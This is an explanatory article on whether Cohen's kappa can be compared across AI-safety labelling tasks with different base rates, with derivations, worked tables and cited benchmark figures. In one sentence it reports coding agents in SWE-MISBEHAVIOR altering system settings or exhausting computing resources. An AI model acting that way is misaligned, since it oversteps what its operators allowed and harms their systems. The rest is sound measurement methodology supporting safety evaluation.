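# Can Cohen's kappa be compared across safety-labelling tasks with different base rates?

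## What does Cohen's kappa measure, and why is it reported for safety labels?

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. It adjusts the share of items on which they agree for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each category. The psychologist and statistician Jacob Cohen published it in 1960, and researchers in medicine, psychology and linguistics used it for decades before people began labelling chatbot output.

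In AI safety, the items being labelled are usually pieces of text. Two annotators independently mark a language model's response as harmful or not harmful. Often one of the annotators is a language model, called an automated judge. If the two disagree a lot, their labels are a poor basis for training a filter or for ranking models by how dangerous they are. Kappa is a widely used single-number summary of how well they agree.

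### From a table of labels to kappa

Suppose two annotators each label the same 50 responses:

| | Annotator 2: harmful | Annotator 2: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: harmful | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Annotator 1: not harmful | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The two annotators give the same label to 20 + 15 = 35 of the 50 responses, so their raw agreement (p_o) is 35/50 = 0.70. Annotator 1 labels 50% of the responses harmful and annotator 2 labels 60% harmful, so their label rates are p1 = 0.50 and p2 = 0.60. Statisticians call these rates marginals because they come from the margins of the table. The label-rate gap is the difference between the two rates, here 0.10.

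Raw agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that chance agreement depends on the number of categories and the balance between them. Two people who label at random, using all categories equally, agree on half the items when there are two categories and on a third when there are three. If two annotators each independently call 5% of responses harmful at random, they still agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the responses.

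Cohen's remedy was to work out that second kind of figure for the annotators at hand and subtract it. Chance agreement (p_e) is the raw agreement to expect if both annotators kept their label rates but labelled independently of each other:

p_e = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

For the 50 responses this gives 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.50. Kappa is then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

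Kappa's numerator is the agreement beyond chance. Warrens (2014), in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, describes the denominator as the largest value the numerator could take. Independent labelling would produce 25 matches on average, and perfect agreement would produce 50. These annotators reached 35, which is 10 of the 25 possible matches beyond chance.

Rearranging the same formula gives κ = 1 − (1 − p_o)/(1 − p_e), which compares disagreements instead. The annotators disagree on 30% of the responses, where independence would have them disagree on 50%, so they have 60% of the expected disagreement and kappa is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Kappa is 1 when they never disagree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as independence predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Unless agreement is perfect, kappa is always lower than raw agreement.

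### What "chance" means here

Chance agreement, p_e, is calculated only from each annotator's label totals, so it doesn't measure how often annotators guessed, and kappa doesn't remove lucky guesses. Suppose annotator 2's 50 labels, 30 "harmful" and 20 "not harmful", were reassigned at random to the 50 responses. Averaged over all possible assignments, 25 would match annotator 1's labels, which gives a p_e of 0.50. This value would be the same even if both annotators had read every response carefully.

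*AdversaBench* (2026), which tests an automated system for attacking language models, also describes chance agreement as two judges voting "independently at their own base rates". We call those rates label rates, and use base rate (b) for the share of items that are truly positive, in tasks where it makes sense to assume a truth. An annotator who flags too many items has a label rate above the base rate.

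Independence is a debatable baseline, and Artstein and Poesio note that the assumption has drawn much criticism. Unlike kappa, some coefficients, such as Gwet's AC1, start from a model of guessing. Kappa calculates p_e from the label rates in the sample, so replacing half the harmful responses with harmless ones will normally change p_e, even if neither annotator changes how they judge anything.

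### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Several coefficients related to kappa differ from it mainly in how they calculate chance agreement. Scott's pi, from 1955, replaces the two annotators' separate label rates with their average, so it can never exceed kappa, and it equals kappa when the label rates are the same. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two annotators; despite its name, it generalises pi, not Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha also pools the label rates, handles missing labels, and can count some disagreements as worse than others. With two annotators and nominal labels (labels with no order among them), alpha is pi with a small-sample correction, and it approaches pi as the number of items grows. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures for language research, wrongly calls alpha "mathematically equivalent" to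 Cohen's kappa in this case. On a table of 100 utterances that Artstein and Poesio use, kappa is 0.348, pi is 0.341, and alpha, calculated from the same counts, is 0.344. If every count is multiplied by ten, alpha drops to 0.341 and kappa does not change. (For the 50 responses above, alpha and kappa are both exactly 0.40, but this is a coincidence.) These differences are small when the annotators' label rates are close. A more common mistake is using a two-annotator coefficient for a larger group. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), an audit of AI-evaluation papers, criticises a hate-speech study that averaged Cohen's kappa over pairs of annotators although the annotators changed from item to item.

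### Why safety researchers report it

Anyone who publishes labelled data has to show that other people applying the same instructions would produce much the same labels. Agreement between annotators is evidence of this, but it cannot show that the labels are right, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio point out.

Safety researchers also use kappa to check whether an automated judge can stand in for people. A typical example is *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems. Six people labelled model responses for violations of a rubric, with two people on each of 90 items. The human pairs reached 88.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.76. The automated judge, compared with each person in turn, reached 86.7% and 0.71, and the researchers concluded that it was about as consistent with people as people were with each other.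 These two kappas can be compared fairly safely because they come from the same 90 items, so the base rate is the same for both.

Researchers disagree about how kappa behaves when one label is much more common than the other. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis, uses kappa on the ground that it is robust to imbalance, since most labels were expected to be negative. By contrast, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that skewed labels, which are common in safety evaluation, can lower kappa and alpha even when judges usually agree, so it also reports raw agreement. Other researchers report only raw agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* lists figures of 72–77% for contractors who ranked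 model outputs and 95.9% for labels of whether a web-browsing agent had succeeded.

### Three kinds of label, and where their base rates come from

A harmful-content label, the simplest kind, records whether a prompt or a response is harmful. Two mental-health experts labelled counselling replies this way in *MHSafeEval* (2026). Red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and a red-team label records whether an attempt to make a model misbehave succeeded, or how harmful the result was. A preference label records which of two responses is better. *AdversaBench* contrasts the last two kinds. Its judges decide whether a single response broke a rule, while earlier work on automated judges had them choose between two answers.

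The base rate of a harmful-content label depends mostly on where the items came from. Most requests to chatbots are harmless, so a random sample of ordinary traffic contains few positives. Tests of agents on routine work can also contain few. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, the agents altered system settings or exhausted computing resources so rarely on some tasks that chance agreement came close to 1. Safety benchmarks tend to contain many positives, because their makers collect harmful prompts on purpose. For *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests Arabic language models, two annotators both judged 390 of 500 prompts (78%) harmful.

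The base rate for red-team labels is the success rate of the attacks, so it depends as much on the model under attack as on the prompts. Attacks that nearly all fail against a well-defended model might nearly all succeed against a weak one. *AdversaBench* describes adversarial testing of a weak target as an extreme case of skew, meaning label rates far from an even split.

Some researchers select suspect items because random ones would teach them little. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) drew its prompts from the mistakes of a guard model, a classifier that screens text for harm. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.55 on whether these prompts were harmful, which the researchers attributed to choosing borderline cases. Selecting items this way can change the base rate, and it also lowers agreement by making the items harder to label. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models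 on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) shows how large the combined effect can be. A single annotator checked automated labels in four categories and agreed with 93 of 100 in a uniform random sample of responses, but with only 15 of 25 further responses taken from two of the categories on certain types of input.

Researchers can largely set the base rate of preference labels by randomising which response appears first. "The first is better" will then be true of about half the pairs, whatever the quality of the responses. *CHIRP* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, used kappa on preference labels to compare AI judges' preferences with people's.

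### The Landis and Koch bands

Researchers usually want a word to describe a kappa value, and most of the terms they use come from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. The table lists the kappa range for each term, alongside results that safety and preference researchers have described using these terms.

| Kappa | Band | Result described this way | Raw agreement |
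|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – | – |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 0.11, AI judge against human preferences (*CHIRP*) | 69.3% |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 0.33–0.39, AI judge against experts (*MHSafeEval*) | 77.9–86.8% |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 0.55, between human annotators (*Paved with True Intents*) | – |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 0.71, AI judge against people (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 86.7% |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | – | – |

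Landis and Koch introduced the bands while working through one data set, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans had sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as useful for discussing that example. The neurologists' kappa, calculated from their table, is 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for those in New Orleans. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, acknowledge that the bands are arbitrary but make a stronger claim for them, describing them as a guideline that Landis and Koch recommended to practitioners.

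Safety papers now apply words like "substantial" and "moderate" to almost any kappa. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, calls a kappa of 0.66 between two automated safety classifiers "substantial" agreement, and kappas of 0.47 and 0.48 between other pairs of judges "only moderate". On the scale that *AdversaBench* quotes, 0.66 would also be moderate. Some researchers treat a cut-off as a pass mark. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), for example, cites 0.60 as an industry standard. A University of York teaching page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, is more careful, saying that what counts as good agreement depends on what the labels are for.

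None of these scales takes account of the base rate. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the automated judge agreed with people on 86.7% of yes-or-no labels, and kappa was rated "substantial". In *MHSafeEval*, the best raw agreement was 86.8%, also on yes-or-no labels, but kappa was rated "fair". The published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.54 in the first study and roughly 0.8 in the second, if each is treated as coming from a single table. Kappa can also rank results in the opposite order from raw agreement. The *SalamahBench* annotators agreed on 91.0% of final labels, which had twelve classes, with a kappa of 0.888. They agreed on 94.2% of a set of yes-or-no decisions, but with a lower kappa of 0.839. The researchers advise caution in comparing the two kappas directly.

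Readers often compare kappas across tasks, even between papers that share neither annotators nor items. If one paper reports a kappa of 0.5 for harmful content and another reports 0.5 for successful attacks, a reader will naturally conclude that the two pairs of annotators did about equally well. That conclusion assumes that 0.5 means the same thing on both tasks.

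## What values can kappa take when one label is rare?

Kappa can reach 1 only when the two annotators use each label at the same rate as each other, so its highest possible value can differ between tasks. A kappa of 0.5 means something different on a task where the maximum is 1 than on one where it is 0.6. In the earlier example of 50 responses, one annotator called 50% harmful and the other 60%. Those rates limit kappa to between −0.80 and 0.80, so the actual value of 0.40 was half of the maximum.

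For given label rates, kappa has a lowest possible value, the floor, and a highest possible value, the ceiling. When a label is rare, the floor is always close to zero. The ceiling may still be 1, but a small difference between the two raters' label rates can lower it substantially.

### Deriving the ceiling and the floor

Let annotator 1 be the one who uses "harmful" less often, so that p1 ≤ p2, and suppose that "harmful" is the less common label overall, so that p1 + p2 ≤ 1. (If it is the more common one, the same formulas work with the rates for "not harmful".) Write *a* for the share of responses that both annotators call harmful. The label rates then determine the other three cells:

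| | Annotator 2: harmful | Annotator 2: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: harmful | a | p1 − a | p1 |
| Annotator 1: not harmful | p2 − a | 1 − p1 − p2 + a | 1 − p1 |
| Total | p2 | 1 − p2 | 1 |

Raw agreement is the sum of the top-left and bottom-right cells, 1 − p1 − p2 + 2a. Chance agreement is the same expression with p1p2 in place of *a*. Putting both into the definition of kappa gives

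κ = 2(a − p1p2) / (p1 + p2 − 2p1p2)

Once the label rates are fixed, only *a* can vary, and kappa increases linearly with it. No cell can be negative, so *a* lies between 0 and p1.

At a = p1 the top-right cell is empty: annotator 2 has flagged everything that annotator 1 flagged. This gives the ceiling:

ceiling = 2p1(1 − p2) / (p1 + p2 − 2p1p2)

At a = 0 the top-left cell is empty, because the annotators have no flagged response in common. This gives the floor:

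floor = −2p1p2 / (p1 + p2 − 2p1p2)

Sahu and Demirtas (2024) derive the same limits differently in *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data*. With two labels, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between the annotators' labels multiplied by a factor that is 1 when the two annotators' label rates match and smaller when they don't. Known limits on the correlation therefore imply limits on kappa. Sahu and Demirtas also show that kappa can range from −1 to 1 only if both annotators split the items evenly between the two labels.

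With two labels, annotators can disagree about every item only if p1 + p2 = 1. The University of York teaching page gives the lowest possible kappa as −p_e/(1 − p_e), which assumes that raw agreement can drop to zero (p_o = 0). If both annotators flag 5% of responses, that formula gives −9.5. The true floor is −0.05, because two people who each leave 95% of the responses unflagged must agree on at least 90% of them.

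### When both annotators flag equally often

If both annotators apply the label at the same rate p, the ceiling formula simplifies to 1 for every value of p. Two annotators who flag the same 10 responses out of 1,000 have a kappa of 1, as do two who flag the same 500.

Kappa can get near 1 even when a label is rare. The common claim that it can't confuses the range of kappa with its value at a particular raw agreement. Sahu and Demirtas come close to the same mistake when they list as a disadvantage that kappa may be unable to approach 1 even though raw agreement does. In their example, a human and an automated rater have 94.2% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.555. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 0.87, but kappa's ceiling could be anywhere from 0.555 to 1, depending on how much of the 5.8% disagreement came from a gap in label rates. Kappa was 0.555 because the raters disagreed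 44.5% as often as they would have if they had labelled independently. If their label rates were equal, only those disagreements kept kappa below 1.

Skew raises kappa's lowest possible value even when both annotators flag the same share of items, p. That minimum is −p/(1 − p), which is −1 at an even split, −0.25 when both annotators flag 20% of the items, −0.11 at 10%, −0.05 at 5% and −0.01 at 1%.

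Kappa's lower limit matters when a label is rare, because a kappa near zero then covers a wide range of behaviour. For most other purposes, Cohen's view that the limit is mainly of academic interest, quoted in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (Safak, 2020), is fair, since nobody hopes for a negative kappa. Suppose two annotators each flag 50 of 1,000 responses. If they flagged independently, they would have two or three flagged responses in common, on average, and a kappa of about 0. If they had none in common, perhaps because one looked only for violent content and the other only for fraud, kappa would be −0.05. On a task with an even split, having no flagged responses in common would give a kappa of −1, which is much easier to notice.

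### Narrow and broad ideas of harm

The ceiling drops below 1 only when the label rates differ. If annotator 2 flags more responses than annotator 1, the two must disagree on at least the surplus, p2 − p1. The ceiling can therefore also be written as

ceiling = 1 − (p2 − p1) / (1 − p_e)

The denominator is the disagreement to expect from independent labelling, and it shrinks as labels become rarer. The same label-rate gap then takes a larger bite out of kappa. These are calculated values for a gap of two percentage points:

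| Label rates | Disagreement expected from independent labelling | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | 50.0% | −1.00 | 0.96 |
| 19% and 21% | 32.0% | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| 9% and 11% | 18.0% | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| 4% and 6% | 9.5% | −0.05 | 0.79 |
| 2% and 4% | 5.8% | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| 1% and 3% | 3.9% | −0.02 | 0.49 |

In every row, annotators at the ceiling agree on 98% of the items.

To see what this means for people, suppose two annotators would put 1,000 responses in exactly the same order, from most to least harmful. One has a narrow idea of harm and flags the worst 20. The other has a broad idea and flags the worst 40. They have no dispute about which responses are worse than which, only about where harm begins, and their kappa is 0.66. If one had instead flagged the worst 490 and the other the worst 510, kappa would have been 0.96. On the Landis and Koch scale that is the difference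 between "substantial" and "almost perfect". (Real annotators would not necessarily keep a two-point gap if the mix of responses changed.)

For rare labels, the maximum kappa depends much more on the ratio of the two annotators' label rates than on the difference between them. If R is annotator 2's odds of flagging an item (the share flagged divided by the share not flagged) divided by annotator 1's, the maximum is exactly 2/(1 + R). When labels are rare, the odds are almost the same as the rates, so kappa can reach only about two-thirds if one annotator flags twice as often as the other, and about a half if one flags three times as often. Near an even split, the difference in rates has to be much larger to lower the maximum by the same amount. For example, label rates of 41% and 59% give a maximum of 0.65.

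When harm is rare, one rater flagging twice as often as another is a small difference in strictness. It could easily come from a rubric that leaves one borderline category open, such as medical advice without a warning, or from an automated judge with a slightly low threshold. Using the correlation instead of kappa wouldn't avoid the problem, because at label rates of 2% and 4% the correlation cannot exceed 0.70.

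### Dividing kappa by its ceiling

If one annotator applies a label to 2% of items and the other to 4%, kappa can't exceed 0.66, so it seems unfair to judge them against 1. One remedy is to report kappa as a share of its maximum. A kappa of 0.40 then becomes 0.40/0.66 = 0.61.

The proposal goes back to Cohen's 1960 paper, which gave the formula for the maximum, and later researchers have adopted or rediscovered it. Safak's "centralized agreement score" takes the difference between raw agreement and chance agreement and, when raw agreement is above chance, divides it by the largest difference the label rates allow. The result is kappa divided by its maximum. Below chance, the score divides by the difference between chance agreement and the lowest possible agreement instead, so it always runs from −1 to 1. Safak presents it as a measure of "intent-to-agree" that removes the effects of the label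 rates.

It helps to know what the division calculates. For two labels, a little algebra turns kappa over its ceiling into

(s − p2) / (1 − p2)

where s is the share of annotator 1's flagged responses that annotator 2 also flagged. Suppose annotator 1 flags 200 of 10,000 responses, annotator 2 flags 400, and 125 responses are on both lists. Annotator 2 has confirmed 62.5% of annotator 1's flags, where independent labelling would have confirmed 4%, and the formula gives (0.625 − 0.04)/0.96 = 0.61. The 275 responses that only annotator 2 flagged don't count against the pair, except through a small adjustment for chance.

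Dividing kappa by its ceiling removes the disagreement that the annotators' different label rates make unavoidable. Cohen had already raised the main objection, that this disagreement has the same bad consequences as any other ("in short, it is disagreement", quoted in Safak). With the labels above, the estimated rate of harmful output from a model is 2% using one annotator's labels and 4% using the other's. Training a filter on annotator 2's labels gives it twice as many harmful examples as training it on annotator 1's.

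In one of Safak's examples, one rater puts 10% of the items in category A and the other puts 90% there. They agree on only 20% of the items and their kappa is 0.02, but their score is 1, because 20% is the highest agreement possible with their label rates. The score is also extremely unstable in such a case, because a single item can move it from 0, the chance level, to 1. With 100 items, the first rater puts 10 in A. If the second rater labelled independently, they would put 9 of those 10 in A on average, which gives a score of 0. If they put all 10 in A, the score is 1.

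When a label is rare, the ceiling on kappa is unstable even if the annotators' flagging rates are not far apart. If two annotators flag 4 and 8 of 200 responses, the ceiling is 0.66. If the first had flagged one more, it would have been 0.76. In a small sample, one borderline case can therefore noticeably change the number a researcher uses when dividing kappa by its ceiling.

A defender of the division can reply that a label-rate gap and a dispute over particular items are different problems, and that kappa combines them. The statistician Vanbelle observes that kappa-like coefficients in general mix bias between the raters with disagreement over how to classify the items. In medicine, Sim and Wright's *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) likewise lists bias, separately from prevalence, as a factor that can influence the size of kappa. The two problems also have different remedies.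 Annotators can close a label-rate gap by agreeing on a threshold for the label, and when one rater is an automated judge, researchers can often close the gap by moving the judge's threshold. Neither step helps if the annotators disagree about which responses are the bad ones.

This is a good argument for reporting two figures, but it doesn't justify replacing kappa with the ratio. In the example with 10,000 responses, the annotators disagree about 350. The label-rate gap accounts for 200 of these, and the annotators could have avoided the other 150 without changing how many responses either of them flagged. Some researchers call these two parts quantity and allocation disagreement. Independent labelling would have produced 584 disagreements, so kappa falls 0.60 short of a perfect score, with 0.34 due to the gap and 0.26 to the other disagreements. A reader who sees only the ratio, 0.61,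 can't tell that the gap is the larger part.

The division also doesn't make scores comparable across tasks. Safak says that the score can compare tables only when they have the same chance agreement and the same range of possible agreement, which tasks with different base rates seldom have. To address this, Safak converts the score into the raw agreement it would correspond to if both annotators used all labels equally often. For two labels and a positive score, this is (score + 1)/2, so 0.61 becomes about 80%. But this figure depends only on the score and always ranks pairs of annotators in the same order, so if the score doesn't compare two tasks fairly, the converted figure can't either.

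### More than two labels

Cohen's method for finding kappa's ceiling works with any number of labels, so it applies to the many safety taxonomies that have a "safe" label and several kinds of harm. The highest possible raw agreement is the sum, across all labels, of the smaller of the two annotators' rates for each label. Putting this sum into the kappa formula in place of p_o gives the ceiling.

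Safak's formula gives the lowest possible raw agreement between two annotators. If their rates for one label add up to more than 1, the minimum is the amount above 1. Otherwise, it is zero. This can happen for at most one label, because each annotator's rates across all labels add up to 1. For example, if two annotators both mark 90% of responses "safe", they agree on at least 80% of the responses, however many harm categories the taxonomy has.

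Sahu and Demirtas find the same floor by computer search. Their algorithm checks whether any table with the given label rates has zero agreement. If none does, it finds the lowest possible agreement by repeatedly halving the interval between zero and the highest possible agreement. In one of their examples, the first rater's rates for three labels are 80%, 15% and 5%, and the second rater's are 80%, 10% and 10%. Kappa's ceiling is 0.85 and its floor is −0.18. Wrongly assuming that agreement could be zero would put the floor at −1.94.

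They also drew label rates at random 100,000 times for each number of labels. Zero agreement was possible in 69% of cases with three labels, 95% with four and 99.8% with eight. The figure for eight labels is so high because random draws rarely make one of them dominate. In a sample of ordinary chatbot traffic, "safe" usually would dominate, and the shortcut would fail even with a large taxonomy.

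Weighted kappa is for ordered labels, such as severity scores, and counts a disagreement of several steps as worse than a disagreement of one. Its ceiling can be harder to find, because the arrangement with the most exact matches does not always give the highest weighted kappa. Suppose annotator 1 gives half the responses a severity of 1 and half a 2, while annotator 2 gives half a 2 and half a 3. They can agree exactly on at most 50% of responses, which happens when they give 2 to the same responses and are two steps apart on the rest. With quadratic weights, which square the number of steps, weighted kappa is then −0.33. If annotator 2 is instead always one step higher, they never agree exactly, but weighted kappa is +0.33. With linear weights, which count the steps without squaring them, both arrangements give 0. Cohen's method of adding up the smaller rates therefore gives the wrong ceiling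 for quadratic weights.

### A different maximum

"Maximum kappa" sometimes means something else. Umesh and colleagues proposed in 1989 to hold raw agreement fixed and ask which label rates would give the highest kappa. For two labels the answer works out as

p_o² / (1 + (1 − p_o)²)

Annotators reach this value when their label rates are equally far above and below 50% and all their disagreements go in the same direction. At 98% raw agreement, the value is 0.96, which is the ceiling in the table above for label rates of 49% and 51%.

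Unequal label rates produce the highest kappa here, even though a gap between the rates lowers kappa's ceiling, because with raw agreement fixed the gap reduces chance agreement without adding disagreement. Warrens proves several results of this kind in *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* (2014), showing that of two pairs with the same raw agreement, the pair with more similar label rates can have the lower kappa.

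The two maximums can give very different impressions of the same labels. The annotators who flagged 200 and 400 of 10,000 responses had a raw agreement of 96.5%, for which Umesh and colleagues' maximum is 0.93. The annotators' kappa of 0.40 is 43% of that maximum but 61% of the ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling compares them with annotators who flag the same numbers of responses but choose them more consistently. Dividing by Umesh and colleagues' maximum compares them with annotators who disagree just as often on a task where about half the responses are harmful.

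## Why can annotators agree on 95% of items and still get a low kappa?

Two annotators who agree on 95% of a set of responses can have a kappa of 0.90 or just below zero, depending on how often they use the label "harmful". Kappa compares their disagreements with the number expected if they labelled independently. If both annotators rarely use "harmful", that expected number is small too.

Suppose both annotators call the same share p of the responses harmful. If they labelled independently, they would disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of them: p(1 − p) where only annotator 1 flags the response, and the same again where only annotator 2 does. Kappa is then

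κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (2p(1 − p))

At 95% raw agreement the numerator is always 0.05, so only the denominator changes:

| Label rate of both annotators | Disagreement expected from independent labelling | Kappa at 95% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 18.0% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 0.14 |
| 2.5% | 4.9% | −0.03 |

On the Landis and Koch scale, these results range from "almost perfect" to "poor". Kappa falls fastest when the label is rare. Cutting the label rate from 50% to 10% lowers kappa by 0.18, while cutting it from 5% to 3% lowers it by 0.33. The table stops at 2.5% because two annotators who each flag less than that must agree on more than 95% of the responses, even if they never flag the same one.

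Here is the 3% row as counts in 1,000 responses:

| | Annotator 2: harmful | Annotator 2: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: harmful | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Annotator 1: not harmful | 25 | 945 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 950 agreements, 945 are responses that neither annotator flagged. Each annotator flagged 30 responses, but only 5 were flagged by both. If each had flagged 30 at random, they would have both flagged about one response and disagreed on about 58. They actually disagreed on 50.

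### Feinstein and Cicchetti's two paradoxes

The medical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti made this behaviour famous in their 1990 article "High agreement but low kappa". They described two paradoxes. In the first, shown in the tables above, raw agreement is high but kappa is low because both raters' labels are skewed the same way. In the second, which Warrens later proved for two labels, raters with different label rates can have a higher kappa than raters with similar ones, even when raw agreement is the same. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) restates both paradoxes and tests them on a range of examples.

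The statistician Kilem Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, illustrates the paradox about skew with two experiments in which raters A and B agree on 80 of 100 subjects, with 10 disagreements in each direction. When the 80 agreements consist of 40 positives and 40 negatives, kappa is 0.60. When they consist of 70 positives and 10 negatives, it is 0.375. Gwet sees "no apparent reason" why kappa should not be high in both cases.

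For the paradox about unequal label rates, raw agreement is 60% in both experiments:

| | Both positive | Only A positive | Only B positive | Both negative | Label rates (A, B) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60%, 70% | 0.13 |
| Experiment 2 | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60%, 30% | 0.26 |

According to Gwet, most researchers would want experiment 1, where the raters use the labels about equally often, to have the higher kappa. But kappa is twice as high for experiment 2, where A calls subjects positive twice as often as B does. Warrens (2010), in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa*, proves that this effect, shown here with two labels, also occurs when raters sort items into several unordered categories.

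### Skew lowers kappa and a label-rate gap raises it

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) proposed reporting two indices alongside kappa. The prevalence index (PI) is the share of items both raters label positive minus the share both label negative, which equals p1 + p2 − 1. It is zero when the raters' positive-label rates, p1 and p2, average 50%, and it approaches 1 when nearly all labels are positive and −1 when nearly all are negative. The bias index (BI) is the signed difference between the two rates, p1 − p2.

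Chance agreement depends on nothing else. Multiplying out the squares gives p_e = (1 + PI² − BI²)/2, and putting this into the definition of kappa gives

κ = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

For any raw agreement below 100%, a larger PI² lowers kappa and a larger BI² raises it. When both indices are zero, kappa is 2p_o − 1. (Byrt and colleagues proposed that value as an adjusted kappa, PABAK.)

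Gwet's experiment 1 has a prevalence index (PI) of 0.3 and a bias index (BI) of −0.1, and experiment 2 swaps these values. Both have 60% agreement, but the formula gives a kappa of 0.12/0.92 = 0.13 for experiment 1 and 0.28/1.08 = 0.26 for experiment 2. Gwet uses the pair to illustrate unequal label rates, but the experiments also differ in skew, and PI² and BI² contribute equally to the change in chance agreement. To isolate the effect of unequal label rates, we can keep experiment 1's 45 joint positives and 15 joint negatives but change the disagreements from 15 and 25 to 35 and 5. The label rates become 80% and 50%, the average rate stays at 65%, and kappa rises from 0.13 to 0.20.

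Kappa is higher in experiment 2 because the raters' agreement exceeded chance by more. Independent raters with the same label rates would have had 42 joint positives on average in experiment 1 and 18 in experiment 2, while the actual raters had 45 and 25. The raters in experiment 2 disagree mostly because A applies the positive label more readily. They are more consistent about which subjects deserve it, since A also chose 25 of the 30 that B chose. Cohen insisted that a difference in strictness is still disagreement, but raw agreement already counts it and is the same in both experiments.

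With 95% raw agreement, the low kappa comes from the skew towards one label. The gap between the two annotators' label rates hardly matters, because it can't be larger than the share of items they disagree on, so BI² is at most 0.05² = 0.0025. If all 50 disagreements in the 1,000 responses went the same way, so that one annotator flagged 5 and the other 55, kappa would be 0.16 instead of 0.14.

"Prevalence index" is a slightly misleading name, because the index depends on how often raters use a label, not on how often it is true. A study of rheumatoid arthritis makes the difference visible. Rheumatologists looked at pairs of X-rays from 46 patients and judged whether joint damage had progressed, once knowing which X-ray came first and once without knowing. Raw agreement was higher when they knew the order, but kappa was higher when they didn't. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians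 are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, constructed tables that mimic these results, with the raw agreement made equal at 38 of 46 (83%):

| | Both see progression | One does, one doesn't | Neither does | Average label rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order known | 33 | 8 | 5 | 80% | 0.45 |
| Order unknown | 13 | 8 | 25 | 37% | 0.63 |

The X-rays came from the same patients, so the amount of real damage was the same both times, but the rheumatologists' threshold for calling a small difference "progression" changed. Two teams labelling the same chatbot responses under different rubrics could likewise get different kappas, even with the same base rate.

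### Agreement on the rare label

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy, in a companion article, was to give two figures in place of one. Positive agreement is agreement on the positive label alone: twice the number of items that both annotators label positive, divided by the total number of positive labels they used. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the negative label. With *a* joint positives, *d* joint negatives, and *b* and *c* disagreements in the two directions,

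positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

The biologist Lee Dice had described the measure in 1945. De Vet and colleagues like it because clinicians want to know how likely a colleague is to see progression on a patient's X-rays if they see it themselves, and the measure estimates that probability.

In the table of 1,000 responses, the annotators used "harmful" 60 times between them, and 10 of those uses were on the 5 responses that both flagged. Positive agreement is 10/60, or 17%. Negative agreement is 1,890/1,940, or 97%. The same calculation for the other label rates at 95% raw agreement gives:

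| Label rate of both annotators | Responses both flag, per 1,000 | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 75 | 75% | 97% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 25 | 50% | 97% | 0.47 |
| 3% | 5 | 17% | 97% | 0.14 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0% | 97% | −0.03 |

Kappa follows positive agreement closely. When both annotators flag at the same rate p, kappa is exactly the share of the possible improvement over chance that their positive agreement achieves. Independent annotators would have a positive agreement of p, here 3%. The real annotators reached 16.7%, which is 13.7 of the 97 points available above chance, so kappa is 0.14. Negative agreement gives the same result, because it is 97.4% where chance would give 97.0%, and that gain of 0.4 is about 0.14 of the 3 points available. A negative agreement of 97% is therefore weak evidence of reliable labelling,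 since two people who each flagged 30 responses at random would do almost as well.

The annotators in this example fail to agree on which responses are harmful. The low kappa reflects this disagreement, which the raw agreement of 95% obscures. If a developer deleted the 30 responses that annotator 1 flagged, annotator 2 would object to 25 of the deletions and would want 25 other responses deleted.

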